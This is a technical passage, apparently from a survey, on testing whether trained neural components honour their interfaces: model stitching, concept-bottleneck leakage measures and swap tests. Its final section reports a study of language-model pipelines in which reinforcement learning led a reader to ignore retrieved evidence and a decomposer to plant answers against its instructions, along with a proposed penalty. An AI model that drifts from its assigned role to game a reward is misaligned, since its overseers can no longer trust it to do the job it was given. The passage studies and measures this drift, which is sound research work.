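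An untrained donor can show that a test is too easy. When Smith and colleagues repeated the colour-patch experiment with one, it also scored 100% at every join, because colours remain easy to separate after passing through random layers. The control that Bansal and colleagues used would have exposed this problem. Researchers have to repeat it for every new task and join, because an adapter that is weak enough for photographs may be too strong for colour patches.

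A stitch can still measure replacement through an adapter. If a donor and adapter keep the score within the tolerance ε, they have passed for those test conditions. But the pass may depend on a coincidence in the data. In one dataset, each digit always appeared on its own background colour. When a donor that had seen only colours was stitched into a digit reader, the resulting network reached 99.9% accuracy, compared with 97.8% for the digit reader alone. If the stitched network relies on the colours, it will fail when a digit appears on a different background. Testing on data without this pairing would reveal the problem.

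The penalty is also an unreliable measure of quality. The colour donor improved the digit reader, and the digit donor improved the colour network (from 68.6% to 98.5%), so each set of first layers appeared better than the other. Even stitching the digit reader to itself raised its accuracy from 97.8% to 99.5%. The adapter had learned from the new training data, so it may account for part of any improvement.

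This matters less to engineers who only want a working system. *KLAS* (Sanyal, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) uses stitching to build networks of intermediate size from existing ones, and gains up to 1.21 percentage points of accuracy over an earlier method with the same amount of computation. It fine-tunes the stitched networks, so its results don't show how well the frozen parts fitted each other.

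### Why a failed stitch is ambiguous too

The Stylized donor always stayed well below the ImageNet network's 76.1%. This might be because it sent different information, but Smith and colleagues point out that it was also much less accurate on its own task, so its clusters were probably less distinct.

Training the adapter can also go wrong. Smith and colleagues trained one poor stitch between noise and a different type of network from several random starting points, and its accuracy ranged from 40% to 80%. An experimenter who tried only the worst starting point would have greatly overestimated the penalty. Csiszárik and colleagues got the most stable results by starting from the least-squares map P⁺Q and then training on the task.

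Before interpreting a failure, the experimenter should repeat the adapter's training from several starting points and also stitch the receiver to its own first part. This self-stitch has a known solution, an adapter that changes nothing, so a substantial penalty means the training procedure is at fault. It is also the right baseline, because it includes any effect of the adapter itself. If the self-stitch works, a stronger adapter can show whether the donor's code is merely nonlinear. If every adapter fails, the donor may perform its own task poorly, so the experimenter also needs the stand-alone check from the swap tests.

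### Matching the receiver's own activations

One reply to the objection is to stop training the adapter on the task. In direct matching, the adapter learns to reproduce the activations that the receiver's own first layers would have produced:

minimise E‖T(f(x)) − g(x)‖,

where f is the donor, g is the receiver's original first part, T is the adapter and x is an input. The labels play no part, so the adapter has no direct incentive to find an unusual activation that happens to give the right answer. The experimenter then measures the accuracy of the stitched network as before.

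Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, compared the two kinds of training on twenty networks, ten of each of two types. They first checked whether each layer stitched better with itself than with any other layer in the same network. They then checked whether it stitched best with the corresponding layer of a network trained from another seed.

| Correct layer identified | Training on the task | Direct matching | Guessing |
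|---|---|---|---|
| Same network, ResNet-18 | 63.75% | 100% | 12.5% |
| Same network, vision transformer | 24.17% | 100% | 8.3% |
| Different seeds, ResNet-18 | 35.28% | 66.39% | 12.5% |
| Different seeds, vision transformer | 10.00% | 11.85% | 8.3% |

They also trained a separate detector for each layer to recognise activations unlike those that normally occur there. Adapters trained on the task mostly produced activations that the detector could distinguish from normal ones, often perfectly. For some layers, this happened even when the stitch joined a layer to itself and the adapter initially passed its input through unchanged. Where direct matching gave high accuracy, it mostly produced normal activations. These results are much better evidence for the hacking hypothesis than Hernandez and colleagues had. They also give engineers a reason for caution, since a controller may behave unpredictably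 when its inputs are unlike any in its training data.

However, direct matching can be too strict because it counts errors in every number equally, including numbers that don't affect the receiver's output. Csiszárik and colleagues found several layers where direct matching destroyed the network's accuracy but training the adapter on the task largely preserved it. Lenc and Vedaldi had earlier seen a similar effect with linear maps that undo flips of the input image. From the third layer on, the maps with smaller reconstruction errors gave worse classifications.

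A compromise is to match activations at the end of the receiver instead of at the join. *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (2026) reports consistently higher accuracy with this method for the large vision models DINOv2 and SigLIP2. One stitched combination beat both of the models it was made from. The adapter was a two-layer nonlinear network, so it may have contributed some of the improvement.

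Direct matching can also be too lenient. In the last layers of a good classifier, the activations for each category tend to form a cluster. If the donor and the receiver both have one cluster per category, an affine map can send each of the donor's clusters to the matching cluster in the receiver, and the resulting activations look normal. A donor that recognises birds by song and a receiver that recognises them by plumage could therefore pass this test on recordings that include both.

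### Testing what the donor ignores

*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg, 2026) confirmed that direct matching shares this weakness and proposed a further test. Two networks that rely on different cues also ignore different things. For example, a network that classifies pictures by colour will treat two different red shapes as the same, while one that classifies by shape will not.

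The method has three steps.

1. For each training image x, the experimenter starts from random noise and adjusts it until the donor's activations are almost the same as they were for x. The result, x′, may look nothing like x, but the donor can hardly tell them apart.
2. The adapter trains on the new images. Its target is the receiver's own response to x′, measured either at the join, in later layers or at the output.
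3. The experimenter measures how often the stitched network agrees with the original receiver on ordinary test images.

If the receiver ignores the same differences as the donor, it responds to x′ much as it did to x, and the adapter learns a map that works on ordinary images. But if the receiver depends on something the donor ignores, its response to x′ has little to do with x, and the adapter learns the wrong map.

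Athanasiadis and colleagues applied this to a receiver trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and a donor trained on copies with an added pixel whose colour indicated the category. Standard stitching gave high agreement at the deep layers with every training method, including direct matching, but with the new method agreement fell to chance. Results for other donors followed a sensible order. Agreement declined more sharply with depth for a donor trained from a different seed than for the receiver itself, and more sharply still for a donor trained partly without labels.

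As a control, they trained an adapter on the new images with the original labels instead of the receiver's responses. This adapter behaved like a standard stitch, as it should if the donor cannot distinguish x′ from x. Bad images are therefore unlikely to explain the main result.

They also tested whether the adapter would exploit a clue that was absent from both networks' training, by adding the telltale pixels only when training the adapter. Standard adapters learned to use the pixels. The new method greatly reduced this, but did not eliminate it in some types of network.

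Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has an independent measure of how similar two networks are, so they judged the method by whether its results made sense. They tested only image classifiers, and none of the three ways of setting the target was best for all of them. The method may also be too strict a test for someone who wants to replace a component. For example, a new camera module might ignore shadows, while the old one's reports shifted slightly whenever a shadow fell across the table. Because the two modules ignore different things, agreement may fall even though the new module is better. A low score is a good reason to test the replacement under more varied lighting, but it isn't enough to reject it.

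### Stitching components that trained together

Most of these experiments compare networks trained separately, but the first and last layers within each network trained together on one loss. Lenc and Vedaldi in effect stitched across two joint training runs when they connected another ImageNet network's first layers to AlexNet's last layers. The error rate fell from over 99% without an adapter to between 43% and 50% with a linear one, so most of the dependence between the layers was a private code that a linear adapter could translate. This result might not hold for a robot whose camera module and controller exchange only three numbers, because the stitched layers exchanged many thousands and weren't designed as separate components.

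Research on agents that learn to act from images is closer to the robot. *R3L* (2024) reports that encoders (the part that processes the image) and controllers from different training runs did not work together without some alignment. Its remedy is to describe each encoded image by its distances from a fixed set of reference images. If one run's code is a rotated and shifted version of another's, the distances are the same in both:

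‖(Qz + b) − (Qa + b)‖ = ‖z − a‖,

where z is the encoded image, a is an encoded reference image, Q is the rotation and b is the shift. *Perception Stitching* (2024) uses the same idea to exchange camera encoders between robots and reports large improvements, particularly on real-world tasks. Both methods change the interface before the controller trains, so they are ways to build replaceable components. They can't test a system that someone has already trained.

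*Mapping representations in Reinforcement Learning via Semantic Alignment for Zero-Shot Stitching* (2025) describes a method that applies to finished systems. It takes an encoder from one agent and a controller from another, both trained end to end, and estimates an affine map between the two agents' codes from pairs of corresponding observations.

To test the robot, engineers would train it twice and stitch each camera module to the other run's controller. They should also put an adapter between the original partners, because the adapter may improve the score by itself. They can then compute the interaction contrast from the swap matrix using the scores with adapters. The first row below uses the earlier case of strong mutual dependence, and the other two are possible results.

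| | Original pairs, average | Mixed pairs, average | Gap (D/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adapters | 89% | 41% | 48 points |
| Affine adapters, first possibility | 90% | 86% | 4 points |
| Affine adapters, second possibility | 90% | 57% | 33 points |

In the first case, nearly all of the co-adaptation was a linear private code, and the engineers can replace either part by fitting twelve numbers. In the second, something else accounts for most of the gap, perhaps a nonlinear code, a difference in content, or a controller that handles unfamiliar errors poorly.

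Stitching to a component trained only on the contract gives a more specific diagnosis. Let C₀ be a camera module trained only to report measured positions, and K₀ a controller trained only on true positions. Let C₁ and K₁ be the jointly trained camera module and controller.

| C₀ with K₁ | C₁ with K₀ | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | C₁ and K₁ differ from the contract only in their code |
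| Fails | Works | K₁ relies on something that C₀ does not send |
| Works | Fails | C₁ leaves out something that K₀ needs |
| Fails | Fails | Both differences in content, or a problem with the adapters |

The second row would fit a controller that relies on a hidden signal about slippery objects. The third row could arise if every object in joint training stood on the same table, so that C₁ never learned to report height. If an affine adapter works, engineers can also read the private code from the adapter's twelve numbers. For the robot with the 2 cm offset, the adapter from C₀ to K₁ would move every report 2 cm to the left.

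A component trained to the contract may still be better or worse than the one it replaces. Bagheri trained four networks of each of two types to a common contract and exchanged their messages without adapters. On a normalised score where higher is better, one type's score fell from 0.48 to 0.36 when it received the other type's messages instead of its own. The other type's score rose from 0.39 to 0.47 when it received the first type's messages. The experiment could not show whether the messages or the receivers caused this difference.

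The join must also be at the right place. In a related experiment, Bagheri doubled the number of blocks in a small network but kept the exchange point at the same numbered block. Even when a network received its own messages there, it recovered only 68.5% of its normal performance on average and 19% in the worst case. Bagheri solved the problem by moving the exchange to the point where the network had finished the same stage of computation. Two versions of a component can divide their work differently, so engineers should choose the join by the message's purpose.

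Stitching is hardest to apply when components exchange text. If the private code only renames a few symbols, the adapter can be a lookup table, and its size limits what it can learn. For ordinary sentences, the obvious adapter is another language model that rewrites each message. A model that does this well may also be able to solve the task itself, which a weak adapter is meant to rule out. A rewriter that never sees the original question would be safer, but it could still correct mistakes in the donor's message, so it needs the same controls as any other strong adapter.

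## Interface probing: finding information the contract does not mention

Stitching can show that a controller relies on something a donor doesn't send, but it doesn't identify what is missing. If the original camera module adds 3 mm to the height of every slippery object, an engineer has to examine the messages to find that signal. Such a signal is leakage, which is task information that crosses an interface although the contract doesn't provide for it.

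Researchers have studied leakage most closely in concept bottleneck models, because these have a contract that people can check. One network predicts named concepts, such as wing colour and beak shape, from a picture, and a second network predicts the label, such as the species, from those concepts alone. Every number that crosses the interface has a stated meaning, and human annotators have recorded the true values.

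### Three ways to train the same two networks

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) presents models of this kind for two tasks. The first was to identify 200 bird species in 11,788 photographs, using 112 yes-or-no concepts. The second was to grade arthritis in knee x-rays from 0 to 3, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and joint narrowing.

Let g be the first network, f the second, x the picture, c the true concepts, ĉ = g(x) the predicted concepts, and y the label. L_c is the loss for wrong concepts, L_y is the loss for wrong labels, and E is the average over training examples. Koh and colleagues compared the three kinds of training described earlier for the robot.

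*Independent training* minimises E[L_c(g(x), c)] over g and, separately, E[L_y(f(c), y)] over f. This means f is trained on true concepts and receives predicted ones only when the system is in use.

*Sequential training* produces g in the same way, freezes it, and minimises E[L_y(f(g(x)), y)] over f.

*Joint training* minimises E[L_y(f(g(x)), y) + λ · L_c(g(x), c)] over both networks. This objective has the same form as the robot's loss with a penalty for position error, and λ again sets the weight of the contract term.

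The table gives error rates on the birds. In the last column, Koh and colleagues replaced predicted concepts with true ones.

| Training | Species errors | Concept errors | Effect of true concepts on species errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 3.4% | Largest improvement |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 3.4% | Smaller improvement |
| Joint | 19.9% | 3.1% | No improvement |

An ordinary network that learned only species made 17.5% errors, so joint training recovered most of the accuracy that the bottleneck had cost.

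Replacing the predicted concepts with the annotators' values is a swap test with a perfect donor, because the second network stays frozen while its inputs are replaced. The robot's controller was tested the same way, with hand-measured positions. The jointly trained model predicted concepts slightly more accurately than the others, but it did not improve when given perfect ones. This suggests that its second network was not using the numbers only as concepts.

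Joint training did not always have this effect. On the x-rays, supplying true concept values improved the joint model when λ was 1 and made it slightly worse when λ was 0.01. The independent model had the lowest error once all ten concepts had their true values.

Part of the failure on birds probably came from how Koh and colleagues inserted the true values. The second network in the sequential and joint models took unbounded scores as input, so no score corresponded exactly to "yes" or "no". They used the 95th percentile of the training scores for "yes" and the 5th for "no". When they trained a joint model that passed on probabilities instead, its species error rate was higher, at 22.4%, but inserting the true values helped it more than it had helped the original joint model.

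A perfect donor can also fail because the original components learned from bad data. Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, randomly flipped some of the concept labels in the bird training set. Replacing every predicted concept with the true one gave 99.8% accuracy when the training labels were clean, but 53.1% when 40% of them were flipped. The wrong labels are enough to explain that drop, even if the components shared no private code.

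### A definition of leakage

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, found more direct evidence of extra information by reducing the x-ray interface to a single concept. Depending on the concept, the jointly trained models had a typical error of 0.44 to 0.50 grades, not much worse than 0.42 with all ten concepts. A predictor given the true value of the same concept had an error of 0.59 to 0.80, so the single value in the jointly trained models carried far more information about the grade than the concept itself.

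Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, and *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) both define leakage as

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c).

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first term is the uncertainty left about the label when all the true concepts are known. The second is the uncertainty left when the predicted concepts are known as well.

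Suppose a dataset contains equal numbers of two woodpecker species, and the annotators answered "yes" to "solid breast pattern" for both. The true concept leaves one bit of uncertainty about the species. If the first network reports 0.9 for every bird of one species and 0.6 for every bird of the other, both values count as "yes", but they also identify the species. The reported value therefore leaves zero bits of uncertainty, and the leakage is 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

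If each species gets its usual number only 80% of the time and the other number otherwise, the remaining uncertainty is

−0.8 · log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 · log₂ 0.2 = 0.72 bits,

so the leakage is 0.28 bits. The second network can now identify the species 80% of the time, where the contract would allow only a guess.

Ragkousis and Parbhoo found a similar real case. The available concepts could not separate red-bellied from red-headed woodpeckers, but the predicted probability of a solid breast pattern was below about 70% for the red-bellied species and higher for the red-headed.

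Leakage by this definition can never exceed H(y | c), so the measure is less useful when the list of concepts is complete. On the full bird dataset, the 112 true concepts almost determine the species, so the formula gives nearly zero for any model. A model's number for wing colour could encode the whole species, and the formula would not count this as leakage because the other true concepts already supply that information.

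### Leakage without joint training

Separate training removes the incentive to leak, and *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (Zhang, Barry and Brandao, 2025) describes sequential training as a way to mitigate leakage. Some leakage can remain, as *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated with handwritten digits. The task was to tell odd digits from even ones, and the only concepts were "is a four" and "is a five". The researchers removed every four and five from the data, so both concepts were always false. Without leakage, the second network should have been right half the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

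*Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models* (Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple geometric explanation. A basic concept network draws a boundary between "yes" and "no", and the probability it reports depends on how far an example lies from that boundary. The yes-or-no answer leaves out this distance. If odd and even digits tend to lie at different distances from the boundary for "is a four", the probability carries information about the label (odd or even), though nobody trained it to.

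### Probes, rounding and random concepts

A probe is a small model that experimenters train to predict some fact from the messages. To look for leakage, the experimenter chooses a fact that the contract leaves out and compares two probes on new cases. The first receives only the true concepts, and the second also receives the messages. For the robot, the fact could be whether the object is slippery, and the true concepts would be measured positions. If the second probe does clearly better, the messages contain information about the fact that the first probe couldn't get from the true concepts. If it doesn't, the messages may still contain that information in a code too complicated for the probe. A linear probe, for example, can use only a weighted sum of the numbers it receives.

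Mahinpei and colleagues looked for this kind of extra information in an artificial task with three independent concepts, where the label was "yes" if at least two were true. They trained a joint model whose interface named only two of the three. Those two concepts settle the label when they agree, which is half the time, so a predictor that uses only their true values can be right in at most 75% of cases. The joint model was right in more than 90%.

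They then measured how well each of its two messages predicted the missing concept, using the AUC, the chance that the message is higher for a random case where the concept is true than for one where it is false. The AUC was about 0.75 for both messages, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Even when the interface named all three concepts, each message predicted the other two concepts with an AUC of 0.63 to 0.67. Adding a third, unnamed number to the two-concept interface did not solve the problem, because that number did not reliably pick up the missing concept.

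Rounding is a quicker test. The experimenter rounds every probability to 0 ("no") or 1 ("yes"), trains a second network on the rounded values, and compares its accuracy with that of a network trained on the original probabilities. In the woodpecker example, 0.6 and 0.9 both become 1, and accuracy falls to 50%.

But rounding also discards genuine uncertainty. Lockhart and colleagues built datasets to separate the two effects. They also tested a compromise that uses dropout, the random omission of units described earlier. The concept network processes each example many times with different units missing, rounds its answer each time, and reports the share of "yes" answers.

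| Data | Probabilities | Rounded | Share of rounded votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept is clear but unrelated to the label | 85.6% | 49.5% | 49.7% |
| Odd or even digits, with both concepts always false | 67.3% | 50.5% | 50.2% |
| Concept is impossible to determine for one of the two labels | 99.7% | 51.9% | 95.2% |
| Concept is slightly uncertain for one of the two labels | 99.5% | 48.6% | 59.5% |

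In the first two rows, the probabilities give an advantage that the concepts cannot justify, and rounding removes it. In the third row, uncertainty about the concept is a legitimate clue to the label, which rounding destroys and voting mostly preserves. In the last row, voting recovered little of the accuracy, and it is unclear from the experiment how much of the rest was leakage.

The formula for leakage has the same difficulty, because it counts honestly reported uncertainty as leakage whenever that uncertainty helps predict the label. Whether it should count depends on the contract. A report of 0.5 contains extra information if the contract specifies a yes-or-no answer, but it may be the right report if the contract specifies a calibrated probability.

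Random concepts provide a baseline for interface probing. Mahinpei and colleagues drew random boundaries through the space of images of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7, and treated the side of each boundary an image fell on as a "concept". These concepts had no meaning, but the second network could still use them to tell odd digits from even ones.

| Number of random concepts | Accuracy with yes-or-no values | Accuracy with predicted probabilities |
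|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A similar network that received all the pixels scored 99%. High accuracy with a hundred named concepts is therefore weak evidence that the names matter, unless it clearly exceeds the accuracy with a hundred random ones. The middle column also shows that enough yes-or-no answers can describe an image in detail, so rounding each message does not guarantee a narrow interface.

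### Measuring leakage

To apply the formula, researchers must estimate two entropies from a limited number of examples, which is hard when the interface carries many numbers. Ragkousis and Parbhoo simplify the problem with decision trees, which sort examples by applying one test at a time.

1. They train a tree to predict the label from the true yes-or-no concepts. Each end point of the tree holds a group of examples that it could not usefully divide further.
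2. For each group, they train a second tree that can also use the predicted probabilities of the concepts already used to reach that group. The minimum group size stays the same, so any new split must come from the extra information in the probabilities.
3. They measure how much each new split reduces uncertainty about the label.

If a split divides a group s into s₁ and s₂, its leakage is approximately

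H(y in s) − [ (|s₁|/|s|) · H(y in s₁) + (|s₂|/|s|) · H(y in s₂) ],

where |s| is the number of examples in the group.

They applied this to the digits 6, 8 and 9, described by their length, thickness and width. The first tree produced 15 groups. With sequential training, the probabilities could divide three of them further. The largest gain was 0.23 bits, which raised accuracy in that group from 45% to 58%. With joint training, the probabilities could divide six groups, and the same group gained 0.97 bits, which raised its accuracy to 81%. On the bird data, total leakage fell as the researchers added more concepts to the interface.

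The method identifies which concept leaks and for which examples. But it probably underestimates leakage that is spread thinly over many concepts, since a tree that splits on one number at a time may miss it.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure each concept separately. Their concepts-task leakage score for concept i is

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y)),

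where I(a; b) is the information, in bits, that a and b give about each other. The score is the share of the uncertainty about the label that the message removes beyond what the true concept would remove. It is 1 in the first woodpecker example and 0.28 in the second. Because it treats each concept separately, it can detect a wing-colour number that encodes the species.

The interconcept leakage score does the same for pairs of concepts:

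ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ)/√(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ)/√(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ))).

Subtracting the second term matters because real concepts are often related. Black wings and a black back tend to occur together, so an honest report of one gives information about the other.

The CTL score can miss leakage when the concept predictions are poor. By the chain rule for information,

I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y) = I(y; ĉᵢ | cᵢ) − I(y; cᵢ | ĉᵢ).

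The right-hand side is the leakage for that concept minus the legitimate information the message has lost, so a message that leaks half a bit and loses half a bit scores zero.

In one check, Parisini and colleagues found that both scores were close to zero for models that sent only rounded concepts and whose two networks had trained independently. An older score, computed by training extra networks to predict each concept from the messages about the others, was well above zero for the same models.

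The new leakage scores also distinguished models that looked identical by ordinary measures. Two models trained on coloured 3D shapes predicted every concept and every label correctly. When the researchers replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, one model still got every label right, but the other's label accuracy fell to about 33%. The second model had been trained with a tenth as much weight on concepts as the first, and its leakage scores were higher.

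The broadest check compared each model's leakage with how much less accurate its second network was, when given true concepts, than a second network trained on them. Across eight datasets, the correlation of this accuracy gap with CTL ranged from 0.49 to 0.84, with ICL from 0.41 to 0.86, and with the older score from −0.06 to 0.82. These results are good support for CTL as a general warning sign. But on images of skin lesions, where its correlation was lowest, CTL accounts for only about a quarter of the variation between models, so it cannot replace the swap test.

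### What increases leakage

Parisini and colleagues found four main causes.

**Too little weight on the concepts.** Leakage fell as λ increased, then levelled off above zero. When λ was very high, some models failed to learn the task, and some leaked more again. In Ragkousis and Parbhoo's digit task, a jointly trained model labelled 98% of digits correctly with λ at 0.1, 95% with λ at 1 and 56% with λ at 100. A model that sent only rounded concepts labelled 46% correctly. Concept accuracy changed much less, from 83% to 88% and then 91%, so it would have been a poor guide to the amount of leakage.

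**Missing concepts.** When the researchers removed concepts that the task needed, leakage rose in 14 of 15 comparisons.

Leakage can increase when the second network is too simple. If the label depends on combinations of concepts and the second network can only add them up, the first network can do some of the combining and pass on the result, hidden in its messages. Leakage rose in seven of nine comparisons of this kind.

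Unbounded scores can carry more information than yes-or-no concepts require, and models that sent these scores leaked more information than models that sent probabilities.

The last three causes come from the design, so an engineer can address them before training by adding concepts, giving the second network enough capacity, and restricting the format. Raising λ was generally not enough to correct for missing concepts or an overly simple second network.

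### Whether the receiver uses the information

A probe can find information in a message that the receiving component ignores. Independent and sequential training produce identical first networks, so any probe of their messages must give the same result for both. But only sequential training gives the second network a chance to learn what the probabilities reveal beyond "yes" and "no". Koh and colleagues similarly noted that even if a probe predicts a concept well from inside an ordinary network, that doesn't establish that the concept affects the output.

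To detect leaked information, the experimenter edits the message and watches the output. In the woodpecker example, the experimenter changes 0.6 to 0.9 and leaves everything else alone. Both values mean "yes", so under a yes-or-no contract the predicted species should stay the same. If it changes, the second network is using the leaked information.

Arbitrary edits can create combinations of numbers that the receiver never saw in training, and its answer may change for that reason alone. It is safer to swap complete messages between two cases that have the same true concepts but different labels, because the first network really sends both messages. For the robot, an engineer would place a slippery mug and a dry one at the same position, record both messages, and swap them before they reach the controller. If its grip changes with the message, the controller relies on the 3 mm signal.

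Substituting true concepts is a less precise edit, and both good and bad results need careful interpretation. Parisini and colleagues regard a bad result as certain evidence of leakage. That seems too strong, since Park and colleagues produced bad results with wrong training labels, and unfamiliar inputs can also cause them.

Their warning that a good result doesn't rule out leakage is better supported. Their main example is the concept embedding model, which represents each concept by a list of numbers. The first network produces one list for "present" and one for "absent", then mixes them according to the concept's probability. An experimenter can set the probability to 0 or 1, but the network still computes the chosen list from the picture, and the list can contain almost any information from it. When earlier researchers removed up to 90% of the bird concepts, these models stayed about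 as accurate.

Some of these models also receive true concepts during training. On two of five datasets, Parisini and colleagues found that the list selected by the true concept contained more information about the label than the other list. Supplying a true concept could therefore improve the answer partly by letting more leaked information through. This edit isn't a full swap, because the original first network still produces most of the message.

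### Whether to remove it

Researchers disagree about whether leakage is always a fault. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, propose adding a training loss that discourages each message from carrying anything beyond its own concept. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, replies that the lists of concepts used in practice are nearly always incomplete, so removing all leakage would make many models too inaccurate to use. A model can hardly recognise reptiles, for example, if its concepts don't include scales. Espinosa Zarlenga would keep "benign" leakage and train the model to perform well when all its predicted concepts are replaced by the true ones.

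This is a reasonable position for someone who wants an accurate model that accepts corrections. But even benign leakage is a problem for someone who wants to replace a component, because a donor built from the contract will not send the extra information. Parisini and colleagues describe a model that recommends cancer treatment from concepts visible in a local biopsy, such as how aggressive the tumour looks. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the concepts. If the first network detects signs of spread and encodes them in the number for tumour grade, a replacement that reports the grade more accurately could make the recommendations worse.

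In that case, the best solution is to add the spread of the cancer to the contract, so that every future donor has to report it. When nobody can name the missing information, engineers can still swap messages between matched cases to estimate how much of the score depends on it.

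## Role probes in jointly trained language-model pipelines

Components in a language-model pipeline exchange text, and the contract is often just an instruction in a prompt, such as to answer only from the retrieved passages. Such a contract is usually harder to check than a list of concepts. A role probe tests whether a component does its assigned job, regardless of the pipeline's final score.

Cao, Srinivasan and Bakker (2026), in *Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?*, ran such probes on two pipelines during reinforcement learning. In both, accuracy rose while one component moved away from its job, which they call role drift.

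### Two pipelines rewarded only for the final answer

The first pipeline answers yes-or-no questions. A query writer turns the question into a search query, a fixed keyword-matching retriever fetches a passage, and a reader answers from the question and the passage. The query writer and the reader both start as the same 3-billion-parameter model. The reader's prompt includes instructions to use the passages and to point out when they don't support an answer.

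The second pipeline answers questions that take several steps. A decomposer with 7 billion parameters receives the question and supporting passages and writes two to four simpler sub-questions, which a solver with 0.5 billion parameters answers in order. The decomposer is supposed to refer to earlier answers by number. For example, if the question is about the population of the country that contains Mount Everest, the second sub-question should ask for the population of "#1". The prompt gives a sub-question that names Nepal instead, and labels it a mistake. Cao and colleagues chose a weak solver partly because it increases the pressure on the decomposer to take over the solver's work.

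The reward in both pipelines depended only on the final answer. For each question, the researchers sampled several attempts and trained the models to make attempts that scored above the group's average more likely. They ran ten passes through the training data with each of three random seeds. The reader pipeline had some supervised training first, but the decomposer pipeline started from the original models.

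### Passages that imply the opposite answer

The researchers tested the reader by replacing the passage with one that implied the opposite answer. One question was whether Mount Tamalpais and Mount Diablo are in the same state. Both are in California, but the replacement passage puts Mount Diablo in Nevada, so a reader that relies on the passage should change its answer from yes to no. Passages would change in the same way in practice if someone updated the documents after a fact changed.

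The share of answers that matched the new passage fell from 86% to 54% during training. The paper's main table gives 58.9% rather than 54%, averaged over three seeds near the end of training. Cao and colleagues don't explain the difference, which may come from the choice of seeds or training stage. Both figures are close to 50.6%, the score they give for a reader that ignores every passage.

However, the floor depends on how good the reader's memory is. Suppose the reader follows the passage on a share f of the questions and answers the rest from memory, which is right with probability m. The replacement passage reverses the correct answer, so a correct memory now counts as an error:

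score = f + (1 − f)(1 − m).

If memory is no better than guessing, a fall from 86% to 58.9% means that f dropped from 72% to 18%. If memory is right 70% of the time, f dropped from 80% to 41%. The drift is large in both cases, but the second reader still uses the passage fairly often. Asking each question with both passages and counting how often the answer changes would give a clearer result.

Cao and colleagues suggest the reader drifted because the retriever sometimes fetches a wrong passage, which makes relying on memory safer. In their preliminary tests, before any training, the model followed the replaced evidence 65.9% of the time with the reader's prompt and 58.0% with a neutral prompt that didn't mention passages. Supervised training must have raised the rate to about 86%, and reinforcement learning then brought it back to roughly the untrained model's level with the neutral prompt.

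### Answers planted in the sub-questions

For the decomposer, the researchers measured the share of sub-questions that contained an answer the solver was supposed to find. This share rose from 14% to 60%, while the pipeline's accuracy rose from about 24% to 55%. After the fourth pass through the data, the share tripled within a single pass. Planting an answer helps immediately because the solver can copy an answer it could not have worked out.

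One of their example questions is which other county borders the county where Imperial, Texas, is located. The decomposer named Pecos County in its last sub-question instead of writing "#1". That breaks the instruction, but the solver still had to find the final answer, Crockett County. If the count includes intermediate answers like this one, as the example suggests, fewer than 60% of the sub-questions gave away the final answer.

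The decomposer was taking the answers from the passages and not from memory. When the researchers removed the passages, accuracy fell to 5%.

### Role Anchor as a measuring device

Each of these probes fits only one job. Cao and colleagues also propose a more general measure, Role Anchor, which compares a model's predictions under its role prompt with its predictions under a neutral prompt. For the text so far, h, and a possible next token, v (a word or part of one), the role prompt's effect is

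u(h, v) = log p(v | h, role prompt) − log p(v | h, neutral prompt).

A positive value means that the role prompt makes the token more likely. Subtracting the average effect over the k most likely tokens gives the centred effect ū. The penalty compares it with the centred effect in a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning:

L = average over positions of (1/k) · Σ (ū_now(v) − ū_before(v))².

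Training then maximises the reward minus λ · L, where λ is the strength of the anchor. The experiments used k = 5.

Suppose the passage puts Mount Diablo in Nevada and the only possible tokens are "no", which follows the passage, and "yes".

| Reader | P("no"), neutral prompt | P("no"), role prompt | Centred effect on "no" | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 50% | 80% | +0.69 | 0 |
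| Role prompt has stopped mattering | 20% | 20% | 0 | 0.48 |
| Better under both prompts | 80% | 94% | +0.69 | 0 |
| Worse under both prompts | 6% | 20% | +0.69 | 0 |

In the first row, the effects are ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.47 for "no" and ln(0.2/0.5) = −0.92 for "yes". Their average is −0.22, so the centred effects are +0.69 and −0.69. In the second row, both effects are zero. The penalty is 0.69² = 0.48.

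The third row shows why centring is needed. The reader has improved, and the role prompt still multiplies the odds of "no" by four. Without centring, the penalty would be 0.09, and training would work against this improvement.

The reader in the last row contradicts the passage 80% of the time, but its penalty is zero because the role prompt still multiplies the odds by four. Cao and colleagues prove that the penalty is zero exactly when the role prompt's relative effect is unchanged, even if the model's overall behaviour changes. A high penalty is therefore a good warning sign, but a low one doesn't establish that the component does its job. The measure also depends on the role prompt having a real effect. In the original models, the prompt raised evidence-following by only 8 percentage points and lowered the share of planted answers from 21% to 13%.

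In the experiments, the penalty did keep both components close to their original behaviour.

| | Reward only | Reward with Role Anchor |
|---|---|---|
| **Reader pipeline:** accuracy | 44.7% | 38.0% |
| Answers that follow the replaced evidence | 58.9% | 86.9% |
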